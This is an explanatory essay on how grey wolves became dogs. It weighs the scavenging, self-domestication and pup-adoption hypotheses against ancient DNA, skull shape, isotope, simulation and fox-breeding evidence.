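# How wolves became dogs: scavenging, self-domestication and the raising of wolf pups

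## The question, and what bones and DNA have settled

The domestic dog descends from the grey wolf and was the first animal that people domesticated. Archaeologists and geneticists place the change somewhere between 40,000 and 15,000 years ago, in Europe or Asia and perhaps in more than one region, when all people still lived by hunting, fishing and gathering. Sheep and goats were domesticated at least four or five thousand years later, and farmers' reasons for wanting them are easier to understand than why Ice Age people would have domesticated wolves. Serpell (2021) points out in *Commensalism or Cross-Species Adoption?* that wolves hunted much the same prey as these people and threatened anyone who strayed too far from the group. People could not have been trying to produce a dog, since they had never seen a domestic animal of any kind. Either they had some other reason for what they did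 with wolves, or they did rather little and the wolves largely domesticated themselves.

Much of the disagreement comes from words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Suppose a wolf lives near a hunting camp. People pass by for weeks without harming her, and she stops running when they appear. This is habituation, the loss of fear through repeated harmless exposure, and it involves no social bond. Her flight distance, meaning how close a human can come before she runs, has shrunk. Serpell insists that a short flight distance is different from tameness, because such a wolf tolerates people for the sake of food and may still bite them.

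If someone takes one of her pups from the den and raises it in the camp, early contact leads the pup to form social bonds with humans, a process called socialization. It grows into an animal that accepts and seeks human company, which means the people have tamed it. Taming happens within one lifetime, and neither the mother nor the pup has changed in any way that it could pass on, so the tame wolf's own offspring would be born ordinary wolves. Domestication is inherited change over generations that fits a population to life with humans, so a single wolf cannot undergo it.

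Inherited change of this sort requires selection. Suppose the she-wolf's descendants inherit different levels of fearfulness. If the calmer ones eat better near the camp and so rear more young, without anyone choosing them, that is natural selection. If people decide which animals live or breed, it is artificial selection. People may do this without meaning to change the breed. Someone who kills a wolf that bit a child, for example, is only trying to keep the camp safe. Biologists call this kind of artificial selection unconscious.

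Three accounts of the dog's origin draw on these processes. According to the scavenger hypothesis, wolves began associating with people by feeding on waste around camps or villages. These wolves would have been commensals, animals that live off another species' food or waste without harming or helping it. The bolder ones would have done best, and people would have found uses for them only later.

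The self-domestication account adds that natural selection for friendliness, without deliberate breeding by humans, then changed the wolves' minds and bodies. On this view, traits such as floppy ears and white patches were by-products of a change in temperament.

According to the pup-adoption hypothesis, people began domestication by taking wolf pups from dens, raising them and keeping the tamest, and dogs descend from the animals that stayed and bred.

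These three ideas address two questions. Scavenging and pup adoption are rival views of who started the association. Self-domestication is a view of what shaped the animals afterwards, and its rival is selection by humans, whether unconscious or deliberate. Answers to the two questions can be combined. People might have begun by raising pups, with natural selection in the camps causing most of the later changes, or wolves might have come for scraps and then met people who killed some and fed others. Any such combination has to fit the physical record, which became much firmer in March 2026.

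### The oldest certain dogs

Early dogs looked so much like wolves that researchers can seldom tell them apart from bones alone. Nuclear DNA, which comes from both parents, separates them clearly, but mitochondrial DNA, which comes only from the mother, does not always do so. Until recently the oldest dog confirmed by nuclear DNA was one from Veretye in north-west Russia, about 10,900 years old. Two studies that *Nature* published together on 25 March 2026 pushed that date back by almost five thousand years.

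For *Dogs were widely distributed across western Eurasia during the Palaeolithic*, Marsh, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) sequenced nuclear genomes from eight canids (members of the dog family) and compared them with 139 ancient dogs and wolves and 276 modern canids. Six of the eight grouped with dogs. The oldest, from Pınarbaşı in central Türkiye, lived about 15,800 years ago. Another, from Gough's Cave in south-west England, lived about 14,300 years ago, and the same deposit held a wolf of the same age. Mitochondrial DNA places these two dogs on one small branch of the maternal family tree, together with three canids that archaeologists had long suspected were dogs, from Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany, Kesslerloch in Switzerland and Grotta Paglicci in Italy.

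The Pınarbaşı and Gough's Cave dogs come from opposite ends of the known range, yet they are genetically more similar to each other than either is to any other dog. Marsh and colleagues estimate that their last common ancestor in the maternal line lived about 16,900 years ago, plausibly between roughly 18,600 and 15,900 years ago. They infer from the older limit of that estimate and the date of the Gough's Cave dog that a single, closely related population spread across western Eurasia between about 18,500 and 14,000 years ago.

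The people at these sites were much less alike than their dogs. They belonged to three populations with different ancestries and toolkits, which archaeologists call Magdalenian, Epigravettian and Anatolian hunter-gatherers. The humans at Gough's Cave were Magdalenian and show no Epigravettian ancestry, so Marsh and colleagues suggest that dogs spread with Epigravettian people about 16,000 years ago and that other groups acquired them by exchange. They concede that, with so few remains, dogs could have spread in other ways. Laurent Frantz, who helped lead the study, argues in SNSB's *Oldest dog DNA in world discovered* that animals worth exchanging and feeding must have had a purpose, possibly as an alarm system, but that purpose is a guess. If the exchange took place, people by then controlled at least some dogs well enough to hand them over.

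Bergström, Furtwängler and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic history of early dogs in Europe*, studied a larger and worse-preserved collection of 216 remains. In 95 per cent of those from before farming, less than a twentieth of the DNA came from the animal itself. The team made short synthetic strands that match 486,547 variable positions in the canid genome, let them bind to the matching fragments in each sample, and washed the rest away. This raised the share of useful DNA ten- to a hundredfold in most samples. The researchers then measured how much ancestry each animal shared with the Basenji, a living African breed. About 500 readable positions were enough to tell a dog from a wolf, and the team classified 141 of the 216 remains.

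At Kesslerloch, a Magdalenian site, 62 of the classified remains came from wolves (some perhaps from the same wolf) and one came from a dog that lived 14,200 years ago. This dog shares ancestry with dogs worldwide, so the early European dogs cannot have come wholly from a separate domestication. It is also genetically closer to later European dogs than to Asian ones, so the dog population had already begun to divide, and Bergström and colleagues think it reasonable to put domestication several millennia earlier. Dogs have about a third less genetic diversity than the wolves of the late Ice Age, and the Kesslerloch dog already showed this loss, which suggests that the loss came with domestication itself.

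In *Grey wolf genomic history reveals a dual ancestry of dogs* (2022), Bergström, Stanton and colleagues found that dogs are genetically closer to ancient wolves from eastern Eurasia than to those from Europe, and that some dogs in the Near East and Africa also have ancestry from a second wolf source. The 2026 data fit an eastern source for the first European dogs, but they leave open where dogs were domesticated and how many times.

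### Older "dogs" that were wolves

Before these studies, the first dogs seemed to be much older. Ovodov and colleagues (2011), in *A 33,000-Year-Old Incipient Dog from the Altai Mountains of Siberia*, argued that a skull from Razboinichya Cave came from an early dog. Druzhkova, Thalmann and colleagues (2013) supported them in *Ancient DNA Analysis Affirms the Canid from Altai as a Primitive Dog*, using mitochondrial DNA, which such work relied on at the time. Others proposed dogs from Goyet in Belgium, Předmostí in Czechia and Eliseevichi in western Russia. Drake, Coquerelle and Colombeau (2015), in *3D morphometric analysis of fossil canid skulls contradicts the suggested domestication*, compared skulls in three dimensions and grouped the Goyet and Eliseevichi animals with wolves. Galeta and colleagues (2020), in *Morphological evidence for early dog domestication in the European Pleistocene*,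 defended the idea of early dogs, reporting that the supposed dogs had shorter skulls and wider palates and braincases than wolves from the same regions. Nuclear genomes settled the question by showing that canids from all four sites belonged to wolf populations that have since died out.

| Site | Approximate age (years) | Result from DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Goyet, Belgium | 34,000 | Wolf (nuclear) |
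| Razboinichya, Siberia | 33,000 | Wolf (nuclear) |
| Předmostí, Czechia | 28,500 | Wolf (nuclear) |
| Eliseevichi, Russia | 17,600 | Wolf (nuclear) |
| Pınarbaşı, Türkiye | 15,800 | Dog (nuclear) |
| Gough's Cave, England | 14,300 | Dog (nuclear) |
| Bonn-Oberkassel, Germany | 14,300 | Dog (mitochondrial only) |
| Kesslerloch, Switzerland | 14,200 | Dog (nuclear) |
| Grotta Paglicci, Italy | 14,100 | Dog (mitochondrial only) |

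A canid from Erralla in Spain, about 17,000 years old, may be an earlier dog than the one from Pınarbaşı, but so far the genetic evidence that it was a dog consists of short fragments of mitochondrial DNA.

Bones from old sites can be misread in other ways too. Bergström and colleagues did find dog bones at Goyet and Předmostí, but radiocarbon dating showed that they were 2,300 and 2,900 years old and had entered older ground later. Bones from Gnirshöhle in Germany dated to about 15,400 years ago and contained dog DNA, but the DNA was especially similar to that of the Bernese Mountain Dog, a modern breed, so it was almost certainly contamination. A small 13,700-year-old canid from Goyet had red stains and marks of human handling, but its ancestry was entirely wolf.

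Genetic reclassification shows only that these animals did not belong to the lineage of living dogs. As Bergström and colleagues note, it does not rule out that people had tamed some of them, or even that a separate domestication had begun and failed.

### Graves and diet

The dogs identified with certainty did more than live near people. At Pınarbaşı, people buried newborn and juvenile dogs in the same area as their own dead. At Gough's Cave, people shaped human skulls into cups and engraved human bone, apparently as part of funerary cannibalism, and they also pierced the dog's jaw.

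The best-known case is the grave at Bonn-Oberkassel, where quarrying uncovered a man of about 40, a woman of about 25 and a young dog just before the First World War. Basalt blocks and red hematite powder covered the remains. Janssens, Giemsch and colleagues (2018), in *A new look at an old dog*, re-examined the dog, which died at about 27 or 28 weeks, and identified a single tooth from a second, older dog. The puppy's teeth have bands of defective enamel, which form when illness disrupts a growing tooth. The team used the position of the bands to date bouts of illness to weeks 19, 21 and 23. The puppy also had severe gum disease, which is very unusual at that age and also suggests illness.

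They favor a diagnosis of canine distemper, a viral disease that runs for about three weeks and kills most dogs in the second week. They argue that a puppy this sick would have needed people to keep it warm and clean and give it water for weeks, while it could do nothing useful in return. The inference is open to doubt because laboratories cannot test bone for the virus in the usual ways, such enamel bands can have other causes, and the care left no trace apart from the puppy's survival. Still, the puppy's repeated grave illness and its burial with two humans make it hard to believe that people were indifferent to it. This dog lived some 1,500 years after the Pınarbaşı dog, however, so its treatment doesn't show how people treated the first wolves.

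Burial alone does not show that an animal was a dog, either. *Burying Dogs in Ancient Cis-Baikal, Siberia* describes a wolf that hunter-gatherers buried in one of their cemeteries several thousand years later.

Marsh and colleagues also estimated what dogs and people had eaten by measuring the heavier form of nitrogen, which builds up in animals at each step of the food chain, in separate amino acids from bone. At Gough's Cave, dogs and people had a similar mixed diet. So did the wolf from the same cave, so the team warns that the method cannot distinguish a domestic canid from a wild one. The evidence from Pınarbaşı is more suggestive. The bones of newborn pups there, which reflect what their mothers ate, show signs of food from water, and the layers where people lived contain many remains of small freshwater fish, probably caught with nets. Marsh and colleagues conclude that humans provisioned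 the dogs "directly or indirectly". This does not settle the central dispute, because a dog fed fish by hand ends up with the same nitrogen as one that finds fish heads on a rubbish heap.

### An early barrier, and a late change of skull

Dogs and wolves have shared western Eurasia for more than 15,000 years, but Marsh and colleagues find little or no wolf ancestry in dogs beyond limited mixing in the Near East. Pigs and cattle, by contrast, interbred extensively with wild boar and aurochs after farmers brought them to Europe. In the Near East, the Pınarbaşı dog already shows a slight affinity to local wolves, and a 7,000-year-old dog from Tel Hreiz in Israel had between 13 and 19 per cent wolf ancestry, depending on the method. By 2,300 years ago, the figure had fallen below 5 per cent in dogs from Ashkelon, also in Israel. The Gough's Cave dog has some ancestry whose source the team could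 not identify. The Kesslerloch dog's ancestry can be explained without a substantial contribution from western wolves.

So a strong barrier to interbreeding existed by the late Ice Age, even though wolves and dogs turned up at the same caves. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which dogs long remained only loosely separate from the wolf population. No one knows what the barrier was. People may have controlled matings or killed the offspring of wolves, or the animals may have kept apart on their own.

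The change in the skull becomes visible only much later. Evin and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence and diversification of dog morphology*, built three-dimensional models of 643 canid skulls from the past 50,000 years. They measured how far each one departed from the average modern wolf skull, according to Current Archaeology's *Science Notes* (2026). Every Ice Age skull grouped with the wolves. The first with a distinctively dog-like shape is from Veretye, about 11,000 years ago. The University of Exeter, whose researchers co-led the work, reports that a reduction in size becomes detectable between 9,700 and 8,700 years ago, and a wider variety of shapes from about 8,200 years ago. By the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, dogs had twice the variety of the Ice Age specimens and already half the variety found today.

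Together with the genomes, these dates mean that dogs existed for almost five thousand years before the oldest dog-shaped skull in the sample. Few Ice Age skulls survive, so earlier examples may turn up. But the order makes sense if skulls change slowly. Carly Ameen, who co-led the study, told Michigan Public for *The origins of your dog's unique look may be older than you think* (2025) that the relationship between wolves and people must already have been under way when the skull changed.

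The same reasoning applies to the DNA, and it limits what the whole record can show. The Pınarbaşı animal was already a dog, from an existing population of dogs. A wolf that lingered at the edge of a camp in some earlier millennium, or a pup that someone carried home, would have had a wolf's genome and skull, and an archaeologist could hardly tell its bones from those of a wolf hunted for its fur. *The human-initiated model of wolf domestication* points out that the bones of very young wolves, like those of human babies, rarely survive at Ice Age sites, so their absence is weak evidence against adoption. Evidence about the first steps has to come largely from other sources, especially living wolves and dogs and the habits of recent hunter-gatherers.

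## Wolves that fed on human waste

The best-known version of the scavenger hypothesis comes from Raymond and Lorna Coppinger, American biologists who trained sled dogs and studied livestock-guarding dogs before they published *Dogs* in 2001. In their account, people settle in a village and throw away scraps, which wolves bold enough to come close can eat without hunting. Most of these wolves run when a person appears, which wastes energy and leaves them less time to eat. A wolf with a shorter flight distance lets people come closer before it runs, so it can keep eating. If pups partly inherit their parents' flight distance, natural selection makes the wolves around the village calmer over many generations, until they diverge from the wolves in the forest.

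Selection would have had to greatly reduce wolves' fear of people. According to Nautilus' *Love Your Dog?* (2013), wolves on average flee when a human is still 200 metres away, while free-ranging dogs in Ethiopia let people come within about five. But today's wolves may be shyer than Ice Age wolves were. Jung and Pörtl's *Scavenging Hypothesis* (2018) points out that centuries of hunting across Europe, Asia and North America have favored the shyest wolves. Wolves on Ellesmere and Baffin Islands in Arctic Canada, which people never hunted on a large scale, show much less fear. If Ice Age wolves were like them, more wolves could have fed near people from the start, but boldness would have given any one wolf less of an advantage over the others.

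In 2001 the Coppingers told Barbara Petura, in *A Talk with Ray & Lorna Coppinger*, that their account drew on the anthropologist Frederick Zeuner, who thought that many domestic species began as crop pests, and on a Russian fox-breeding experiment. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz told an older version of the story in *Man Meets Dog* (1953). He imagined bands of hunters some 50,000 years ago, with jackals following them for leftovers. The jackals barked when a sabre-toothed cat came near, so the hunters began leaving food out to keep them close. Many generations later, the boldest jackals were joining the hunt by day. Serpell calls this an imaginative fable and thinks that every later version goes back to it. In Lorenz's version people fed the animals on purpose quite early, whereas in the Coppingers' version human intentions played no part until much later.

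### Dogs that live on rubbish

Most of the Coppingers' evidence comes from living dogs. In Nautilus' *Only Street Dogs Are Real Dogs*, an extract from their second book, *What Is a Dog?* (2016), they estimate that about 850 million of the world's billion dogs are village or street dogs, which find their own food and choose their own mates. They watched such dogs on the Mexico City dump and on Pemba, an island off Tanzania where people regard dogs as unclean and keep them out of their houses. Village dogs in Africa, India, China and Venezuela have much the same size and build. The dogs on Pemba have never been near a modern breed, so they can't be mongrels descended from stray pets. The Coppingers concluded that natural selection had adapted these dogs to scavenging.

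They also worked out why a scavenger should be smaller than a wolf. For illustration, they assume that a growing wolf needs 2,500 calories a day and takes two years to become an efficient hunter, by which time it has eaten about 1.8 million calories. A dump dog needs about 1,000 a day and can begin finding its own food at ten weeks, after eating only 70,000. It also uses almost no energy to get its food, since garbage trucks bring it.

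All this shows that dogs can live by scavenging and that natural selection can maintain their form without breeders. It is weaker evidence about origins, because dogs could have existed before there were dumps and moved onto them later. Serpell adds that many free-roaming populations barely sustain themselves unless owned dogs join them. The animal behaviorist Patricia McConnell, who reviewed *What Is a Dog?* and found it "light on science, and heavy on anecdotes", highlights one of its observations. The Coppingers saw fat puppies and healthy adults on the Mexico City dump but few juveniles. They suggest that growing dogs need more food than they can find there and get it by attaching themselves to people and following them home. If so, even dump dogs rely on human affection at one stage of their lives, and a wolf that merely tolerated people could not have got food this way.

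The Coppingers also mention that wolves, coyotes and jackals often scavenge at dumps, but only when no people are there. This supports the idea that fear keeps wild canids from the food. But it also means that a shy wolf can come at night, so a short flight distance is less of an advantage than the argument requires.

### From villages to hunting camps

*Dogs* places the change at village dumps in the Mesolithic, the last period of hunting and gathering before farming. By 2016 the Coppingers were linking it to the growing of grain, and they answered "Probably not" to the question of whether dogs existed before agriculture. Serpell doubts that permanent populations of canine scavengers were possible before the first large towns, about 8,000 years ago. Yet hunter-gatherers at Pınarbaşı had dogs 15,800 years ago, so scavenging at village dumps cannot explain the first dogs, though it may have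 changed dogs later. Jung and Pörtl note that dogs began adapting to starchy food only about 7,000 years ago, and that northern breeds still show very little of this adaptation.

Other supporters of scavenging place it at the camps of nomadic hunters instead. Serpell quotes a 2009 article in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that describes the less fearful wolves scavenging around such camps and becoming useful, first as guards and soon afterwards as hunters. According to a 2015 report in *Science*, wolves fed on carcasses that people left at the edges of campsites. This avoids the problem with the date, but hunters' camps would not have had a lasting dump, because the band is small and moves on, and whatever it leaves behind soon rots or disappears.

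### A simulation of 15,000 years

Some critics also doubted that natural selection could have split wolves into two populations quickly enough. In *Rapid evolution of prehistoric dogs from wolves by natural and sexual selection*, Elzinga, Kulwicki and colleagues (2025) tested this objection with an agent-based model, a computer simulation that follows individual animals and applies the same rules to each one every year. Each run simulated the 15,000 years from about 30,000 to 15,000 years ago.

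Every animal in the model has an age, a sex and a tolerance score between 0 and 1. The scores range from typical wary wolves near 0 to animals with a short flight distance and little aggression near 1. A run starts with 500 animals, most with low scores. Food comes in units of either human waste or wild prey, and each unit feeds one animal for a year.

All the animals compete for the human food first. The program draws one at random, with odds proportional to its score, and the animal gets a unit of food with a probability equal to its score. If it fails, it drops out of this round and the program draws another. Animals that got nothing then compete for wild food under the same rules, except that 1 minus the score replaces the score, so wary animals have the advantage. Any animal that still has no food starves.

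Suppose two animals, with boldness scores of 0.9 and 0.1, compete for one unit of human food. The bolder one has a 0.9 chance of going first, and if the first animal fails, the other gets a turn.

| Animal | Goes first and succeeds | Goes second and succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (0.9) | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.891 |
| Shy (0.1) | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.019 |

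The bold animal is about 47 times as likely to get the food. In the remaining 9 per cent of cases neither does.

The rule also favors specialists in either food over generalists, as long as there is enough of both foods. An animal with score *t* that gets one try at each food fails at both with probability (1 − *t*) × *t*, which is 0.25 for a score of 0.5 but only 0.09 for a score of 0.9 or 0.1.

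A pup normally received a score between those of its parents, plus a little random noise. One pup in a hundred was a mutant and could have any score. In half of the runs with the default settings, females mated with adult males at random. In the other half they mated assortatively, meaning that a female considered only males within 0.2 of her own score and favored the most similar. Every ten years the program applied Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a set of values has more than one peak. A population counted as split only if the test kept finding more than one peak for 1,500 years in a row.

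The population split in 74.2 per cent of the default runs with assortative mating, after a median of 8,030 years, but never with random mating. Under the inheritance rule, the pups of a bold animal and a shy one usually fall between their parents in boldness, so each new generation fills the gap that selection has been opening.

The 74.2 per cent figure depends on the chosen settings, so it is not the probability that scavenging wolves would have become a separate population. Only 6.7 per cent of runs produced a split when the settings varied across wide ranges, still with assortative mating in every run. Splits were rarest where the food supply was steady, mutations were rare and human waste made up little of the food. The default settings put the yearly swings in food near the top of the range, and so favour a split in this respect.

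The model includes human waste but no humans, so nobody chases or kills the wolves. In one version of the default runs, waste makes up 15 per cent of all food throughout, enough for as many as 75 of the 500 animals to live on nothing else. In the other, it rises steadily from nothing to 30 per cent. Elzinga and colleagues say they tested only the objection about time and neither proved nor disproved the hypothesis. They add that the objection about lack of food may have substantial merit, because the amount of waste was among the settings that most affected the results.

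Assortative mating also needs a cause. Bridgett vonHoldt, an evolutionary biologist at Princeton, told Brookshire (2025), in *Maybe dogs didn't need us at all to domesticate themselves*, that it probably depended on which wolves were nearby. Wolves that spent their time around people would mostly meet others that did the same. This is easier to imagine beside a village than behind a band that keeps moving. Still, dogs had largely stopped interbreeding with wolves by the late Ice Age, so something kept them apart.

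### How much a camp could spare

Serpell's main objection is that Ice Age people produced too little waste. He cites estimates that they lived at densities of 2 to 12 people per 100 square kilometres, and that a wolf needs up to 6 or 7 pounds of high-protein food a day to breed successfully. To support one wolf in 100 square kilometres, each person would have to leave half a pound of edible food every day if 12 people lived there, and as much as three and a half pounds if only two did.

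A founding population of wolves would also have needed more waste than one Ice Age band produced. According to figures Jung and Pörtl take from *What Is a Dog?*, a founding population needs 20 dogs, and each dog needs the waste and feces of 14 people. That makes 280 people, while Ice Age bands had 20 to 50. At the densities Serpell cites, that many people would have been spread over between 2,300 and 14,000 square kilometres. On the Coppingers' own illustrative figures, a wolf uses two and a half times as many calories as a village dog, so 20 wolves would need the waste of 700 people.

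The best reply is that wolves did not have to live on waste alone. If a wolf got a tenth of its food from camps, the 12 people would each need to leave only about an ounce a day, and hunters who had just killed a large animal may have had plenty to spare. But a wolf that gets little of its food near people also gains little by being unafraid of them, which weakens the argument that scavenging favored less fearful wolves.

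Living wolves take waste when they can. Raymond Coppinger told Rosie Mestel, in *Ascent of the Dog*, that wolves in Alaska and Italy are always at dumps. In a part of western Iran with almost no large wild prey, researchers found wolves living on food from human sources (Mohammadi, Kaboli and colleagues, 2019, *Anthropogenic food resources sustain wolves in conflict scenarios of Western Iran*). Another team put GPS collars on 19 North American wolves and found that those with livestock carcass dumps in their ranges made heavy use of the ground nearby (Petroelje, Belant and colleagues, 2019, *Subsidies from anthropogenic resources alter diet, activity, and ranging behavior*). However, none of these wolves depended on hunter-gatherers, who would not have produced carcasses the way livestock farmers do.

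Custom may have further reduced the waste available to wolves. Serpell notes that recent hunter-gatherers tend to be careful about how they treat animal remains. The Koyukon of central Alaska, for example, believe that wasting an animal brings bad luck or illness, and they store meat where scavengers cannot defile it. Jung and Pörtl add that the heaps archaeologists find at Ice Age sites consist of stone chips, burned bone, empty shells, and mammoth bones without tooth marks from wolves or dogs. Serpell allows that the mammoth heaps of central and eastern Europe may be an exception to the shortage, because some archaeologists think they are leftovers from hunts. Others think people gathered the bones for building.

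Fox bones offer a more direct test of whether camps left food behind. *Fox dietary ecology as a tracer of human impact on Pleistocene ecosystems* (Baumann, Bocherens and colleagues, 2020) reports carbon and nitrogen isotope measurements from bones found in caves in south-west Germany. These isotopes reflect several years of an animal's diet. Ten of the 38 foxes had eaten roughly equal amounts of rodents and reindeer and hardly anything else. Foxes cannot kill reindeer, and none of the large predators had a matching diet, so the foxes cannot have lived on those predators' leftovers. All ten date from after modern humans reached the area about 42,000 years ago, and these people carried whole reindeer back to the caves to butcher them. Baumann and colleagues infer that the foxes ate the butchery waste.

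This is the best evidence against the claim that hunter-gatherers left nothing behind, whether from custom or from need, but no wolf in the sample shows the same pattern. Baumann and colleagues think that people tolerated foxes because they were harmless, and that large predators could not get at the waste. Mietje Germonpré, a paleontologist in Brussels, told Brookshire that the archaeological evidence suggests people kept large carnivores away from their camps to protect stored food and refuse. Isotope analysis could fail to detect a wolf that got only a small share of its food from camps, or one that scavenged mammoths where hunters had killed them. But a wolf that came to a kill after the hunters had left would not need a short flight distance.

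Jung and Pörtl ask why, if feeding near people was enough to domesticate an animal, this happened to wolves but never to foxes or jackals, which are smaller, safer and keen scavengers. The German foxes strengthen this objection, because some of them fed on human leftovers tens of thousands of years ago and their descendants are still wild. Supporters of the scavenging hypothesis can answer that wolves differed in some other way, perhaps in their social nature, but then scavenging explains less of their domestication.

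Jung and Pörtl are less persuasive when they argue that people would not have given honorable burials to mere scavengers, because dogs that began as scavengers could have become companions by the time of the known burials.

### Living beside unafraid wolves

Serpell also doubts that people would have tolerated wolves scavenging nearby. Between 1987 and 2000, four healthy wolves attacked people on five occasions in Algonquin Provincial Park, Canada. Each had spent weeks or months around campgrounds, taking food from campers and losing its fear of people. On Fraser Island in Australia, the authorities recorded 279 harmful or threatening encounters with dingoes between 1996 and 2001 and classed 40 of them as major or catastrophic. In the worst, two dingoes killed a nine-year-old boy and mauled his younger brother. Later analysis traced most of the incidents to tourists who had fed the animals,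 on purpose or by accident. French archives record more than 3,000 fatal wolf attacks between the fifteenth and twentieth centuries. Most were by healthy animals, and the victims were often women and children.

Ice Age hunters, unlike modern campers, could spear a wolf that came too close. Perhaps people killed or drove off the dangerous wolves and ignored the rest, which would have favored animals that were both unafraid and unaggressive. This is probably the best reply to Serpell, and it may well be true. But people who decide which wolves die are practicing unconscious artificial selection, so this version of the scavenging hypothesis gives humans a role much earlier than the Coppingers did.

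### What scavenging would explain

In the Coppingers' account, people supplied the food, but natural selection acting on fear turned wolves into dogs before people reshaped them by breeding. The Coppingers regard most breeds as recent, since breeders need fences and cages to control which dogs mate. The psychologist Clive Wynne, who favors a similar view, told Nautilus that wolves first became tolerant enough of people to live on their rubbish, then lost much of their hunting skill as they came to depend on that food. People could safely bring them indoors and use them as herders, guards and hunting dogs only after that, he said.

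Fear is only part of the difference between wolves and dogs, however. Selection at a rubbish heap favors an animal that keeps eating while a person walks past, but it doesn't favor one that walks over to greet the person. Even if scavenging made wolves bolder, something else must have made them friendly.

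## Selection for friendliness

Brian Hare, an evolutionary anthropologist at Duke University, and Richard Wrangham, a biological anthropologist at Harvard, think that selection against fear and aggression can itself make animals friendly. Hare's account of dogs begins, like the Coppingers', with bold wolves eating scraps and human feces near camps. But he also tries to explain why their descendants greet people instead of merely tolerating them.

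*Survival of the Friendliest* (Hare, 2017) argues that scavenging favored wolves with lower emotional reactivity, meaning those that responded less strongly to something new or threatening. The hormones and brain chemistry that affect temperament also guide growth before and after birth, so selection on temperament changed the wolves' development, and their coats, ears and skulls changed as by-products. In this account, calmer wolves stopped treating people as a threat and began to use with them the social skills they already used with each other. Once those skills affected how well a wolf did around people, selection could improve them directly.

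"Survival of the friendliest" is Hare's phrase for the idea that natural selection can favor less aggressive animals, whose friendliness may be entirely selfish. Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, writes more specifically of selection against reactive aggression, the impulsive kind, as when a startled animal bites. He treats the domestication syndrome, a set of traits such as floppy ears, short snouts and white patches said to recur in domestic mammals, as a sign that a species has undergone this selection.

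The self-domestication account makes three claims: wolves started the process by approaching people, selection favored friendliness and the bodily changes followed from it, and skill at reading human gestures also came with friendliness. Any of these could be wrong even if the others are right. The shortage of food at Ice Age camps counts against the first claim but not the other two, because selection for friendliness could also have acted on wolves that people had raised.

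To show that such changes can happen without a human breeder, Hare, Victoria Wobber and Wrangham (2012) turned to bonobos, which are much less violent than their close relatives, chimpanzees. They proposed that female bonobos lived where food was plentiful, formed alliances against aggressive males and mated with gentler ones. Bonobos also have smaller skulls than chimpanzees, have less pigment in their lips and tail tufts, and play as adults, which Hare counts as signs of self-domestication. But he reports that they are no better than chimpanzees at using human gestures, although they are more sensitive to where a person is looking. *The founder sociality hypothesis* (Brooks and Yamamoto, 2021) suggests instead that a few apes crossed the Congo River at low water into land with ample food and no established groups, where those that could get along with strangers did best. Both explanations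 assume that the common ancestor of bonobos and chimpanzees behaved much like a chimpanzee, but nobody can observe that ancestor. The bonobo case makes natural selection for tolerance plausible, but it can't show that this happened in wolves.

### Belyaev's foxes

The main experimental evidence comes from Novosibirsk in Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, in 1959. He wanted to find out whether selection for tameness alone would produce the other traits of domestic animals. He started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment with him and led it after his death, describes the procedure in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). An experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it, and repeated the test every month until the pup was six or seven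 months old. The team then put foxes that fled or bit in the lowest class, those that tolerated handling in the middle class, and those that wagged their tails and whined at people in the top class.

By the 1990s the team was typically breeding no more than 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. Dugatkin (2018), in *The silver fox domestication experiment*, puts the overall figure at the tamest tenth of each generation. The researchers did not train the foxes and kept contact with them brief, so that any change would come from breeding. To check this, they moved embryos from tame mothers into aggressive ones and vice versa, and the pups consistently behaved like their genetic mothers. Trut recalls in *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* that when one aggressive female's tame foster pups ran to the cage door to meet people, she growled,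 grabbed them by the neck and threw them back into the nest.

The calm foxes of the first few generations tolerated people but did not seem to enjoy their company. In the fourth and fifth generations, some pups wagged their tails when Trut approached. In the sixth, a few whined for attention and licked the experimenters, and the team created an "elite" class for them. Elite foxes made up 2 per cent of that generation, 18 per cent of the tenth and 35 per cent of the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations, the figure was 70 to 80 per cent.

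The team at first bred from foxes that merely stayed calm, and friendly foxes appeared among their descendants, which is good evidence for Hare's view. But the team then gave the friendly foxes the highest grade and bred from them, whereas nobody would have chosen which wolves bred at a rubbish heap. So the experiment shows how friendliness might first appear among calm animals, but not that it would become common without people breeding for it.

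The selected pups also began to show fear of unfamiliar things at nine weeks or later, whereas ordinary fox pups do so at six weeks. They responded to sounds two days earlier and opened their eyes a day earlier, so they had longer to form bonds with people. After 12 generations, the level of corticosteroids (stress hormones) in the selected foxes' blood was slightly more than half that of control foxes, and after 28 to 30 generations it had halved again. Their brains contained more serotonin, which is thought to restrain aggression.

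A wolf pup with calm parents could have inherited a longer period for bonding with humans, but it needed to meet people during those weeks to form a bond. Belyaev's fox pups saw people from the start, whereas a wolf pup in a den some distance from camp would probably have met none.

The foxes' bodies began to change in the eighth to tenth generations, first with white patches and then with floppy ears and curled tails. Shorter tails and legs appeared after 15 to 20 generations. Trut traces one pattern of white patches to a gene that delays the movement of pigment-producing cells in the embryo by about two days. Some of the late cells may die before they color the fur. These cells come from the neural crest, a group of embryonic cells that also contributes to the face, cartilage and glands. Some biologists propose that selection for tameness changes all these parts at once by reducing the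 number of neural crest cells that move through the embryo or by altering their movement.

The experiment supports the claim that selection for tameness also changes other traits, at least hormones and the timing of development. It does not support the claim that wolves selected themselves, since humans chose every fox that bred. It is a better model of people keeping the tamest wolf pups than of wolves feeding on scraps.

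### Were the foxes wild, and is the syndrome real?

The evidence for the bodily by-products is weaker than most retellings of the experiment imply. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, which had bred them since the late nineteenth century. The island's farmers selected foxes for their coats, including white markings, and photographs from the 1920s show a man feeding and holding unusually friendly foxes. In 1928 one promoter of the trade supplied 65 pairs to start fox farming in Russia. Raymond Coppinger, the best-known advocate of the scavenging explanation, co-wrote this challenge to the main experimental evidence for the by-products.

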